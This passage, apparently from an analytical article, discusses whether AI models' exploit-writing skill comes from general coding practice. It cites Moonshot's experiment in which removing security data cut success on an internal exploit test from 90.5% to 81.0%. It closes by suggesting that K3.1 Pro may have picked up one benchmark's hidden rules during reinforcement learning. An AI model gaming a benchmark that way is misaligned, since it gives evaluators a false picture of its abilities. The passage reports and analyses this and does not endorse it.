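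Moonshot's safety work provides a better test of transfer. According to Maier, the company noticed that its model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with more post-training. It then removed security-related data from an intermediate stage of training and from reinforcement learning but kept the general coding tasks. On an internal test of writing working exploits, the version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version, trained without it, solved 81.0%, still well ahead of K3. Unless the filter missed a great deal, most of the skill came from practice on other kinds of programming. Moonshot had reason to want a larger drop, which makes the result more credible than a seller's claim of transfer. K3.1 Pro may therefore have learned both a broad skill and some of one benchmark's hidden rules from the same reinforcement learning.
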